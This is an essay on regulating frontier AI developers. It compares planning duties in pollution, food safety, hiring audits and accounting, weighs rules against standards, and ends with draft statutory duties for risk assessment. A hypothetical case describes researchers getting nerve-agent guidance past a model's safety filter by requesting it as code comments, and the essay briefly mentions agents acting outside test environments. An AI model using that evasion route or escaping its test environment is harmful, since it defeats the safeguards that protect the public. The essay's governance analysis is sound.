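Coglianese and Lazer (2003) use the term "management-based regulation" for laws that require a company to plan how it will protect the public but leave most of the plan to the company. They contrast these laws with two more familiar kinds of rule. A technology-based rule prescribes equipment or methods, such as a particular chimney filter. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a limit on chimney emissions, and lets the company decide how to achieve it.

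Performance rules work badly when the regulator cannot measure the result cheaply, as do technology rules when companies differ a lot or their methods keep changing. Coglianese and Lazer argue that the case for a planning duty is strongest where both problems occur together. Meat processing is one of their examples, because inspectors can't see or smell bacteria, laboratory results may arrive after the meat has left the plant, and no two plants work in quite the same way.

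Frontier AI fits this description fairly well. Nobody can measure a catastrophe that has not happened, and although the few developers resemble one another at any one time, their methods change within months. But a regulator that knows too little to write a precise rule will also struggle to recognise a good plan.

Companies also have a reason to plan badly, which Coglianese and Lazer illustrate with a simple calculation. A company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a planning exercise will turn up a saving of $1 million. The exercise is worth $100,000 on average, so the company will do it voluntarily if it costs less than that. Now the government announces that it will make companies carry out whatever safety measures they discover, and the company sees a further 10 per cent chance of finding one that costs $2 million. The average result is now

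0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000

before the company has paid for any planning. It would rather not look. If planning costs $50,000, the expected penalty for failing to plan has to exceed $150,000 to change its mind. A developer that fears a test result could delay a release is in the same position.

### Evidence from factories and food plants

The best evidence concerns toxic chemicals. In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws that made factories review their production and set their own goals and procedures for reducing risk. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 plants to compare those covered by these laws with the rest. The covered plants reduced the total weight of their toxic releases by more and were more likely to change their production to create less waste.

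The comparison matters because pollution was falling anyway. Massachusetts partly credited its planning law for an 87 per cent fall in toxic emissions during the 1990s, but many other New England states also beat the national average without a comparable law. Bennear's method deals with much of this problem, but states that adopt planning laws may also be stricter with polluters in other ways. Total weight is also a crude measure, since a pound of a mild solvent counts the same as a pound of something far more poisonous.

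The Massachusetts law required factories to write plans but not to follow them. Even so, about 80 per cent of the plants in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Many of those projects presumably saved money on materials. The gains will probably shrink over time, because factories tend to identify the cheapest improvements in their first plan.

*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011) followed nearly 6,500 plants over a longer period, from 1988 to 2003, and found that state programmes cut the average plant's releases by 11 to 15 per cent. These programmes offered technical help, training, grants and awards, and some charged fees or penalised plants that failed to report, so the result cannot show whether gains from compulsory planning last. Plants responded to the fees and penalties only for chemicals that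 regulators could easily monitor, a finding that bears directly on AI.

Bui and Kapon also found that the federal database marked only two of 17 priority chemicals as regulated under the Clean Air Act, when all 17 were. Chemicals covered by that act make up about half of reported releases by weight, so a researcher who did not check these labels could credit a planning programme with reductions that air pollution law had caused.

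Food safety law imposes a more detailed planning duty. Since the late 1990s, American meat and poultry plants have had to identify what could contaminate the food at each stage, choose the points where they can control it, set a limit for each point and record whether they stay within it. A plant that cooks ham might set a minimum temperature and log the temperature of every batch. After the rule took effect, government sampling found 10 to 60 per cent less salmonella, depending on the product. Illness from seven kinds of bacteria fell by 23 per cent between 1996 and 2001.

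These are before-and-after figures with no comparison group, as Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge. The government set limits for salmonella and *E. coli* alongside the planning duty, and those limits may account for much of the change. The plants' planning was poor. When officials closely examined 47 plants in 2000 and 2001, they found significant violations at 44, nearly always because the plant had not fully analysed its hazards.

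Coglianese and Nash later reviewed environmental programmes in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* and concluded that this approach can produce real improvements, but probably not large or reliable enough ones to make it society's main form of protection. They describe research on paper mills that sorted managers into types, from "true believers" who went beyond the law to "laggards" who resisted their basic obligations. The effect of a planning duty depends heavily on which type of manager carries it out. The evidence on section 404 is similarly mixed, since it seems to have made managers more careful without giving investors much warning of trouble.

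### Compliance on paper

The Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors about once a year to check their safety plans. In roughly half of those visits, the production line it had chosen was not running, so the inspector could only review the paperwork. Three years after the duty began, most processors still had plans that broke the rules.

Meat plants had government inspectors on site all the time who could check whether a plant was following its plan, but most lacked the training to judge whether the plan was any good. Officials in two of the largest inspection offices thought it would take them up to five more years to review every plan.

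Coglianese and Lazer point out that the law relies on companies because they know their own hazards best, but a company gains little by writing down a hazard that is expensive to fix and that no inspector would find. In 2003 the law professor Kimberly Krawiec called the broader problem "cosmetic compliance", arguing that internal compliance programmes often did little to prevent misconduct and existed largely for show, yet still earned companies more lenient treatment from courts and regulators. If that is right, a law that rewards companies for having a programme, whether or not it prevents misconduct, can make matters worse.

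### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 is the closest precedent in AI. Since July 2023, New York City employers that use certain software to screen job applicants have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify applicants. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If the software selects 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.7. American employers generally try to stay above 0.8, because a lower ratio can suggest unlawful discrimination.

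For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5 per cent) had posted an audit. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about jobs such as warehouse work. But *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) also cites a count of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

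Nobody outside the companies could know whether 95 per cent of employers broke the law, because it covers software only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using identical software could disagree about whether they needed an audit, depending on how they described their hiring process. Of 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

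An employer might have no audit on its website because it uses no such software, has decided that the law doesn't cover its software, is still looking for an auditor, or is hiding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance." They could count the employers that complied, but they couldn't tell how many didn't.

Some employers appear to have hidden bad results. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many hiring tools on the market would fall below that threshold. Several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed two ratios below 0.8, although it may have stopped using the software. Employers have a clear incentive to withhold a bad audit, because the city can fine them up to $1,500 a day for a violation,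 or $547,500 over a year, while a published audit could help applicants bring a much larger discrimination claim.

The law did change at least one employer's practices. The company told the researchers that it used hiring software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York City. It may have done this to avoid an audit rather than to treat applicants more fairly.

Enforcement was weak as well. The city relied on complaints, but applicants seldom know what software an employer uses. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller called the city's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. When the staff made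 test calls to the city's hotline, 75 per cent never reached the right department. The city has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their software.

### What has changed at AI developers

SB 53 and the EU's duties have clearly produced new documents. It is much less clear that they have produced safer models.

Companies began publishing policies for managing severe AI risks before SB 53 required them. Sixteen companies promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, a month before the law took effect, twelve companies had published policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all twelve described safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, and that eight set conditions for halting development. SB 53 made such policies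 compulsory and binding for the largest developers, which matters if one of them later wants to drop its policy. But the law does not explain policies that already existed, except perhaps for late changes that companies made in anticipation of it.

Some of the legally binding versions are weaker than the companies' voluntary policies. OpenAI was one of the eight companies with conditions for halting development, but its legal framework omits them. Anthropic's compliance framework was also less substantial than its voluntary policy. The law's influence is fairly easy to see here because both companies wrote these documents for legal purposes. This doesn't mean that either company tests its models less, since their older policies remained in place and a company may do more than it is willing to promise in a document the attorney general can enforce.

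The changes in conduct are harder to trace to the law. OpenAI's training pause and new safety cases, for example, came after the Hugging Face attack, while regulators and the press were asking questions. Such an incident would probably have forced changes at any company, with or without SB 53. The attack also happened more than six months after SB 53 took effect. That counts against any claim that the law had already made testing safe, though one failure doesn't show that the law achieved nothing.

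Researchers have little chance of separating these causes for now. Bennear could compare thousands of plants and had many states without a planning law. SB 53 covers perhaps five to eight companies, nearly all of which also sell in Europe, so researchers have no similar group of unregulated companies for comparison. Models also became far more capable during the same months, which changed both the risks and the tests. Companies submit their summaries of risk from internal use, probably the newest work that SB 53 requires, to the state in confidence.

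The system is also unfinished. *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and colleagues, describes SB 53 as an experiment. In November 2026, Singer and his colleagues were still advising California on how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. A fair test of whether the duties change what companies do would need better records than anyone now publishes. Researchers could list every commitment in each version of a framework, note which ones a developer strengthened or dropped, and ask an auditor how often a test result delayed a release or changed a safeguard. They could also compare a developer's practice before and after its revenue passes $500 million, when the heavier duties begin. There are too few companies for statistics, but case studies would be more informative than counting documents.

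### Why some duties work and others do not

The main weakness of New York's hiring law was that it let employers decide whether it applied to them. The frontier AI laws use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which leaves much less room for argument than "substantially assist", even if outsiders can't easily check a developer's figures. But when a developer updates a model, it still decides for itself whether the change is "substantial" enough to need a new report. If it publishes nothing, the public can't tell whether it judged the change to be minor or ignored the law. Regulators could fix this by requiring a short notice for every update, with the developer's reasons for treating it as minor.

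The duties with the best results also had outcomes that researchers could measure separately from the plan, such as quantities of chemicals and salmonella counts. This limits how far the good results carry over to AI, where a year without a catastrophe proves very little because most years would have passed without one anyway. Near misses are more useful. A regulator could track how often agents act outside their test environments, or how long skilled testers take to defeat a safeguard. But developers would all have to count in the same way, and raw totals would penalize those that monitor their agents closely, because they will report more incidents than those that barely look.

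Planning works best when it uncovers something the company wants to fix. A factory saves money by wasting less solvent, which helps explain why Massachusetts plants carried out plans that no law made them follow. AI developers have a similar interest in protecting their model weights. Eleven of the twelve policies from 2025 covered the security of weights, but only seven committed to testing for a model's full abilities, which is expensive and may produce unwelcome results. The comparison is rough, but it is consistent with companies doing more where they expect to benefit. Legislators should expect the least voluntary effort on tests that could delay a release, and concentrate enforcement there.

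Finally, someone has to be able to tell a good plan from a bad one. Meat inspectors could not, and neither could the officials who found one problem where the comptroller's staff found 17. Even the paid auditors of online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act leaned heavily on the platforms' own benchmarks. California has few people who can do this work yet, but it has far fewer companies to oversee than earlier regulators did. The federal rule on chemical accidents covers more than 25,000 sites, too many for anyone to study closely. A few dozen specialists could read every frontier developer's framework, question the people who ran the tests and repeat some of the work, provided the law gave them access to the models.

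## Short statutes and detailed statutes

Specialists who review a developer's risk assessment need a standard to compare it with. A legislature can set out that standard in detail in the statute, or it can impose a general duty in a short statute and leave the details to regulators, courts, auditors or developers.

Lawyers call the two extremes rules and standards. A rule fixes in advance what people must do, such as filing a report by 15 April. A standard, such as "reasonable care", leaves a court or regulator to decide in each case whether people did enough.

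### When a rule is worth writing

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compares the two mainly by cost. A rule costs more to write because officials have to investigate the problem and settle the answer in advance. A standard costs more to apply because companies need advice on what it means for them and courts have to work out the answer afterwards. People are also more likely to obey a law if they can cheaply find out what it requires.

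Suppose *F* is the extra cost of writing a rule instead of a standard, *n* is the number of times a year that someone applies it, *t* is the number of years it lasts, and *s* is the saving each time. The rule is cheaper overall if

*F* < *n* × *t* × *s*

If technology changes so much that officials have to rewrite the rule *k* times, at a cost of *r* each time, the condition becomes

*F* + *k* × *r* < *n* × *t* × *s*

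In this invented example, a dozen developers each make four assessments a year, or 240 in five years. A detailed testing rule costs $8 million more to write than a standard and saves $50,000 in advice and argument per assessment, or $12 million in total. The rule is worth writing if it lasts the full five years, even if officials have to revise it once for $3 million, but not if they have to revise it twice. If the same rule applied to 5,000 listed companies, each making one assessment a year, it would save $1.25 billion over five years, which is more than it would cost to write the rule and revise it every month.

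The calculation works only for a question that stays the same, such as whether a developer published its report on time for each release. What counts as a good enough test for biological weapons changes with each generation of models, so the same statute may need a rule for the publication deadline and a standard for the test.

Courts can gradually turn a standard into something like a rule, as British judges have done with the "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment. But a dozen frontier AI developers will produce few lawsuits, so a standard for them could stay vague for years unless a regulator publishes guidance.

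These sums also leave out the harm from a wrong answer, which could be far larger than any legal fees. If an outdated rule raised the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster by one in a thousand, it would add $10 million a year to the expected cost. A vague standard that developers ignored could do just as much damage.

Kaplow separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex laws. A law's length doesn't determine whether it is a rule or a standard. SB 53, for example, is fairly long but leaves most of a framework's content to the developer.

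### What makes a rule precise

Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) divides precision into three qualities. A rule is transparent if its words mean the same thing to everyone who must follow it. It is accessible if people can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results its author wanted.

Diver illustrates these with three ways to decide when an airline pilot must stop flying:

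- Nobody may fly after their sixtieth birthday.
- Nobody may fly who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident.
- Nobody may fly whose age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements match a disqualifying combination in a set of tables.

The birthday rule is clear, but it grounds many safe pilots and may let some dangerous ones fly. The "unreasonable risk" standard seems to match the aim, but two officials could easily disagree about the same pilot. The tables may be clear and accurate, but they are hard to use. Even a plainly arbitrary rule can be slow to change. American regulators adopted the birthday rule in 1959, and it lasted until Congress raised the age limit to 65 in 2007.

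Drafters often try to clarify a vague standard by listing factors to consider. Diver points out that this helps little if the law leaves open what each factor means and how much weight it gets. The state AI laws have this weakness, since they list what a framework must discuss without indicating what would be good enough.

Diver also suggests measuring the three qualities by giving invented cases to a sample of the people who will apply the rule. Agreement among them measures transparency, agreement with the drafter's own answers measures congruence, and the time they take measures accessibility. Before finalizing its definition of "substantial modification", an AI regulator could describe ten invented updates to lawyers at a dozen developers and ask which ones need a new assessment. If the lawyers split evenly on four of them, the definition needs more work.

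According to Diver, clear rules matter most where people can easily hide a violation, and flexible ones where a wrong decision would do great harm. An AI developer can easily hide a skipped test, so a statute should state the duty to test clearly, but it should keep the choice of test flexible because the wrong test could miss a catastrophic danger.

Diver expects legislatures to favour open-ended wording because members who disagree can vote for the same text. A vague clause may therefore just mean that legislators never settled their disagreement.

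### How detail can make the law less certain

John Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of regulation, argues in *Making tax law more certain* that rules provide certainty where the subject is simple and stable. In a complex and changing field, advisers look for arrangements that satisfy a rule's wording but defeat its purpose. Legislators respond with more rules, which create more gaps and contradictions. *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design* also concludes that, past a certain point, added complexity makes legal requirements less certain.

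Braithwaite proposes making broad principles binding and using detailed rules only as examples of how the principles apply. If a rule conflicts with a principle, the principle prevails. Pinder's *The coherent principles approach to tax law design* describes a related method that the Australian Treasury was phasing in for some new tax measures, and argues that it can make the law simpler and more certain. A binding principle would have made it harder for xAI to argue that its limit on dishonest answers did not apply to a coding model.

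The best evidence comes from nursing homes. *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) compared how consistently inspectors rated homes in Australia and the United States. Australia had adopted 31 broad standards in 1987, including one that staff should respect residents' dignity. The United States had more than 500 federal standards by 1986, and most inspectors there eventually checked over a thousand federal and state requirements. Braithwaite and Braithwaite had expected the Australian standards to produce unreliable ratings.

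In Australia, an independent rater and the official team assessed a sample of 50 homes at the same time, without conferring. Their total scores had a reliability of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. They gave the same rating 88 per cent of the time even on whether a home had a "homelike environment". In a study of 20 homes in Wisconsin, by contrast, state and federal teams cited 437 failings and agreed on only 8 per cent of them. Two later American studies found agreement rates of 25 and 58 per cent.

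American inspectors could not keep a thousand requirements in mind. They formed a general impression of what was wrong, looked for a requirement to cite, and marked most of the others as met without reading them. One said they repeatedly used about a tenth of the regulations. The long list gave inspectors more discretion, because they could choose which violations to cite and how serious to make them look. Australian teams had to discuss the evidence on all 31 standards and explain each rating to the home's managers.

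The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. The American figures count only failings, while the Australian ones cover every rating, and some of the American teams visited weeks apart. The Australian study also measured agreement only within each state, and 93 per cent of the country's directors of nursing had taken a course on the standards. Without that training, people might have interpreted the same 31 sentences very differently. A regulator overseeing a dozen developers would have to work to build a shared understanding of a short AI law, but could do so fairly quickly.

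### How section 404 grew

The original text of section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had two subsections and fewer than 200 words, and resembled a 1991 law for banks. Congress left the details to the SEC and the PCAOB. The Senate committee said in its report that auditors should not use their new task as a reason to charge higher fees. In 2003 the SEC estimated that the managers' part would cost each company an average of $91,000 a year, excluding auditors' fees.

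In March 2004 the PCAOB adopted Auditing Standard No. 2, which had more than 200 numbered paragraphs and several appendices. Auditors had to test the controls and evaluate how managers had assessed them. They had to trace transactions through every major process themselves, and their own work had to supply the main evidence for their opinion. Managers had no detailed guidance until 2007, so many followed the auditors' standard.

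Costs far exceeded the official estimates. At public meetings in 2005 and 2006, companies complained that auditors were working through checklists and testing trivial controls. The two regulators had already told auditors in May 2005 to use more judgement and concentrate on the largest risks. Auditors had little reason to follow this advice, because clients paid for any excess testing, while testing too little could lead to a bad inspection or a lawsuit.

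The 2004 standard defined a material weakness as a fault that created a "more than remote" likelihood of a material misstatement. Under accounting rules, this meant the same as a "reasonable possibility", but the PCAOB found that some auditors had taken it to mean a much lower likelihood. In 2007 it adopted a replacement standard, now called AS 2201, which uses "reasonable possibility" instead. The main text of the new standard has fewer than half as many paragraphs as the old one. The new standard also dropped the separate evaluation of managers' methods and let auditors rely more on other people's work.

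The usual lesson from this history, that a short statute moves the detail elsewhere, is largely right. Even the shorter standard didn't settle how much work was enough. Audit firms had their own manuals, and inspectors' criticisms created expectations that appeared in no rule. This may be why one company's testing hours more than doubled after 2012, although the standard stayed the same.

Even so, a more detailed statute would not necessarily have been better. The PCAOB replaced the 2004 standard in about three years. If Congress had put that standard in the statute, removing the worst parts would have required another act of Congress. Congress's mistake was to delegate the details without requiring anyone to test the cost on a few companies first.

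Germany's one-sentence duty to detect threats to a company also depends on a much longer auditing standard, which the accountants' own institute wrote. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act is brief, but the code of practice that expands on it has ten commitments on safety and security, each with detailed measures. For this reason, *A Prescription to Retire the Rhetoric of "Principles-Based Systems" in Corporate Law* (Cunningham, 2007) disputes that "rules-based" and "principles-based" are fair descriptions of whole regulatory systems.

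The most important factors are who writes the detail a statute leaves out and whether the public can see and change it. Independent experts drafted the EU code, with comments from companies and others. Under SB 53, the developer writes the detail it then has to follow.

### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulation of frontier AI begin mainly with high-level principles, such as a requirement that systems be safe and secure. Regulators and outside parties would closely monitor how developers apply these principles, and governments would urgently build their own expertise. Regulators would probably add more rules over time. The appropriate level of detail could differ between practices, and some requirements could be rules from the start.

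The recommendation depends on seven assumptions:

- People understand the risks poorly, and the risks change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to invent better ones.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
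- Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be preferable if these assumptions are wrong. The last assumption seems to hold for companies that can raise billions of dollars. The weakest assumption is that regulators can judge practices, since American meat inspectors mostly could not tell whether a safety plan was any good. It becomes more plausible if regulators hire specialists and give them access to the models, so the call for expertise is essential to the proposal.

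Bratton (2004), writing about American accounting after Enron, objects that principles alone do little to restrain self-interested managers, because someone independent has to apply them. An auditor who depends on the client can resist its managers more easily by pointing to a definite rule. Bratton would therefore fix auditors' incentives before moving to principles. The objection applies fully to Illinois, where the developer will choose and pay its auditor.

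Britain's experience with banks supports the same conclusion. Its financial regulator promoted principles-based regulation before the 2008 financial crisis. In 2009 the regulator's chief executive, Hector Sants, conceded that the approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". Weak supervision also contributed heavily to the failure, so the episode is mainly evidence against using principles without close oversight.

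Others would impose even less than a binding principle. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft federal statute, declares prescriptive regulation inappropriate while the technology is young and relies on transparency and ordinary liability for harm. Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, would require companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI research over three years to describe twelve aspects of their safety policy, including the conditions for stopping training, the name of an accountable executive and the extent to which outsiders can reproduce the tests. This is more than SB 53 requires, but each company would still decide how demanding its policy is.

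California has adopted only part of the approach that Schuett and colleagues describe. SB 53 sets no general principle that models must be safe or assessments adequate, and it does not let officials test models themselves. In *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues regard the law as a first step and warn that early choices, including how detailed frameworks should be, will shape California's approach for years. Developers may get used to writing their own rules and lobby to keep doing so, which could prevent the state from going further.

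### Devices between the extremes

A legislature can state the duty in the statute and have an agency write the details. Fewer people need to agree in an agency, so it can usually settle technical questions more easily than a legislature. New York's new AI office can write regulations, but SB 53 gives no California agency a general power to specify what a framework must contain. Ball would let the Federal Trade Commission define a "substantial modification". A federal statute should grant such a power expressly, because since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

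An agency may also never write the rules. Congress addressed this problem in its 1984 hazardous waste amendments, which automatically banned land disposal of the waste if the Environmental Protection Agency missed its deadlines for setting treatment standards. An AI statute could similarly require a new assessment after every change to a model's weights until the regulator publishes a narrower trigger, which would give developers a reason to want the rule finished.

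A statute can also refer to technical standards that somebody else maintains. The SEC does not prescribe one framework for internal controls, so COSO could update its framework in 2013 without a new law. The EU's AI Act lets developers rely on a code of practice until a European technical standard is available. Specialists can revise these documents faster than legislators can, but the companies with the most at stake often supply most of the specialists.

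A safe harbour treats a company as compliant if it takes specified steps. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) is a separate proposal from the audit law that Governor Pritzker signed. It would free a developer from liability for "critical harms", such as an attack with a biological weapon that kills 100 people, if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, published and followed a safety protocol before release, and published a report on its assessments.

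A developer with a substantially similar protocol could instead meet the publication requirements by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice, or by signing an agreement that lets a federal agency evaluate its models. Either route saves the developer from proving the same thing twice, and Illinois would get the detail of the European code without having to write it.

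The clause gives developers too much in return. Read literally, it protects a developer that agrees to be bound by the code and then breaks it, unless the breach amounts to recklessness. The federal route requires a developer to give evaluators access, but not to get a satisfactory result. Illinois would also have no say if the EU weakened its code. A better clause would protect only a developer that can show it followed a specified version of the code for the model in question. It should protect the developer from penalties for a poor assessment, but not from claims by people hurt by the model.

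Expiry dates force legislators to reconsider a law. Ball's proposal would override certain state AI laws for only three years, while the federal transparency duties would continue. Technical rules should also expire, perhaps every two years, so that an obsolete test disappears unless the regulator renews it. The duty to assess risk should not expire, because developers could delay expensive work until they knew whether the duty would be renewed.

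### Two drafts of the same duty

A short version might read:

> A developer shall not release a frontier model, or use one internally, unless it has made a suitable and sufficient assessment of every catastrophic risk the model presents. The developer shall make a new assessment before any change that could materially increase such a risk, and whenever it has reason to believe an existing assessment is no longer valid. It shall keep a written record of each assessment, detailed enough for a competent person with no previous connection to the work to understand what the developer tested, what it found and why it decided to proceed.

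A detailed version might read:

> Before releasing a frontier model or connecting it to any system outside a sealed test network, a developer shall record:
>
> (a) the exact version tested and the exact version to be released or connected;
>
> (b) the result of at least one test for each kind of catastrophic risk, with the tools, time and attempts the model had;
>
> (c) the danger threshold for each test, set before the test began;
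>
> (d) for each result above its threshold, the safeguard added and the result of testing it;
>
> (e) every difference between the two versions in weights, safeguards or tools;
>
> (f) the name of the officer who approved the decision, and the date.
>
> The developer shall repeat the tests in (b) and (d) if it has since trained the model further, using more than 1 per cent of the operations used to train the tested version.

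The 1 per cent figure is invented. A regulator would need evidence from real models before choosing one.

### One case under both drafts

Suppose a developer tests an early version of a model in March and finds that it can give expert help with making a nerve agent. The developer adds a filter, which blocks nearly every dangerous request in a second test. In April the developer trains the model further on programming, using 3 per cent as many operations as the original training. It releases the new version in May without repeating either test. In August, outside researchers get nerve agent instructions from the model by asking for them as comments in a computer program. Nobody is hurt, but the attorney general sues.

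Under the short draft, the attorney general must prove that the April training could have materially increased the risk, or that the developer had reason to doubt its March assessment. The attorney general must also prove that the developer made no adequate new assessment. The state's best evidence is the March result. The developer knew that the model had the dangerous ability and that only the filter kept users from it, so it should have checked any change that might help users get around the filter.

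The developer can answer that the new training data contained no chemistry and that the filter had passed its test. It can call experts to testify that other companies don't repeat weapons tests after modest programming updates. It can also object that the state is judging the decision with knowledge nobody had in May. The attorney general would probably win, because the programming update changed the way users could phrase requests, and a short retest would have been a small burden compared with the danger. But both sides would need experts, and a judge with no earlier AI decisions to follow could rule for the developer.

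Under the detailed draft, the attorney general has to prove which version the developer tested, which it released, how much training took place in between, and that nobody repeated the tests. The developer's own records should settle all of this. The developer could dispute the 3 per cent figure, for instance by arguing that some of the computing power was used to generate data rather than for training. That a retest seemed unnecessary would not be a defence, though a court might reduce the penalty for that reason.

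If the April training had used only 0.6 per cent of the original operations, with the same result in August, the developer would not have breached the detailed draft, provided it completed the record. The case under the short draft would hardly change, because the state does not have to prove how much training took place. A developer could also plan its updates to stay below the detailed draft's limit, although several small updates could together exceed it, because the limit applies to all training since the last test.

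The detailed draft can also prohibit harmless conduct. If the developer had spent 3 per cent on improving translation from Danish, skipping the tests would still be a breach, even if nobody had found any new danger.

Existing law and the Illinois proposal would leave more to the developer:

| Text | 3 per cent more training | 0.6 per cent more training |
|---|---|---|
| Short draft | Probably a breach, after expert evidence | Probably a breach, after expert evidence |
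| Detailed draft | Clear breach | No breach |
| SB 53 | Depends on how the developer's framework defines a substantial modification | Same |
| SB 3444 | No penalty for skipping the retest; the developer might also escape the conditions for its liability shield | Same |

The last result comes from an exemption in SB 3444. A developer need not publish a protocol or report for a new model if it doesn't reasonably foresee a material difference between that model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way. The exemption applies even if the developer found the earlier model dangerous. In this case, the developer could argue that a programming update made no foreseeable difference to the danger, and so keep its liability protection without publishing anything about the new version.

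The two drafts work better together. Following Braithwaite's idea, the short duty would be the binding one, and the list would set the minimum that every assessment has to contain. The statute should add two sentences:

> Recording these elements does not by itself make an assessment suitable and sufficient. If a test has shown a result above its danger threshold, the developer shall repeat that test, and the test of the safeguard, before releasing any version with different weights or safeguards.

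The second sentence would cover the nerve agent case regardless of how much training took place. It requires repeated testing only for dangers the developer has already found, so a model whose tests found no dangers could receive small updates without a full retest. A developer that updates a dangerous model every week would have to automate the tests or release less often.

The drawback of the combined version is that a developer could complete the whole list and still lose in court. The regulator could reduce this uncertainty by answering written questions in advance and accepting its answers as a defence, provided the developer had disclosed the relevant facts. For paperwork errors, Ball offers a useful model. A developer that had substantially complied in good faith by the statute's first deadlines would have 30 days after discovering a minor or technical defect to correct it. The statute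 should never treat an untested safeguard as a technical defect.

### Where each element belongs

A requirement belongs in the statute if it will probably change little over ten years or if it involves a choice that elected legislators should make. It belongs in regulations if it applies to every developer but will need frequent revision. Each developer's framework should cover whatever depends on that developer's models and staff.

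| Element | Statute | Regulations | Developer's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | First thresholds, and a power to designate other models | Updates to the thresholds, up or down | Nothing |
| Risks | The list and the level of harm | New risks, subject to legislative veto | Specific ways each harm could happen |
| Adequacy | "Suitable and sufficient" | Guidance with worked examples | How the developer meets the duty |
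| Timing | Release, first outside connection, and changes after a dangerous result | How much further training requires a retest | Any stricter trigger |
| Tests | Duty to test for every listed risk | Minimum conditions, such as time and tools | The tests themselves |
| Danger thresholds | Duty to set them before testing | Common minimums where experts broadly agree | All other thresholds |
| Safeguards | Duty to test those the developer relies on | Minimum security for model weights | Which safeguards to use |
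| Residual risk | Duty to justify it in writing before release | An upper limit, once somebody can measure the risk | The reasoning for each model |
| Records | Contents, retention period and ban on destruction | File format | Who keeps them |
| Publication | What the public must receive, and the grounds for redaction | Templates | Additional detail |
| Certification | Who signs, and the exact words | Supporting documents | Internal sign-offs |
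| Audit | Independence, access and how the state assigns auditors | Competence, methods and level of assurance | Contact staff and secure access |
| Penalties | Maximums, and who can sue | How the regulator calculates smaller fines | Nothing |

The case for a detailed statute is strongest for record-keeping. The same questions about what to keep and for how long arise at every assessment and don't depend on the latest technology, so the statute can fix the contents of the file and the retention period without much risk that either will become obsolete. Developers can also easily hide violations, which is another reason for detailed rules.

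Even the regulator should be cautious about specifying test methods. It can require that testers have enough time and suitable tools without naming a particular set of hacking puzzles. Before requiring every developer to run a specific test, it should try the test on two or three models and publish the cost. Nobody ran a comparable trial and published its cost before the first section 404 audits.

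It is hardest to decide whether the statute should limit residual risk. How much danger the public should accept is a political decision, so there is a case for setting the limit in the statute, but nobody can yet measure catastrophic risk well enough to enforce a numerical limit. Until somebody can, the developer should still make the first judgement about whether the residual risk is acceptable, but it should have to write down its reasons before release, and the regulator should be able to reject them as inadequate.

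The framework would still matter because it would record how the developer intends to meet the duty and give auditors something specific to check. A developer should be free to change its methods if it publishes the change and the reason, as California already requires for material changes. But it should not be able to lower its legal obligations by rewriting the framework.
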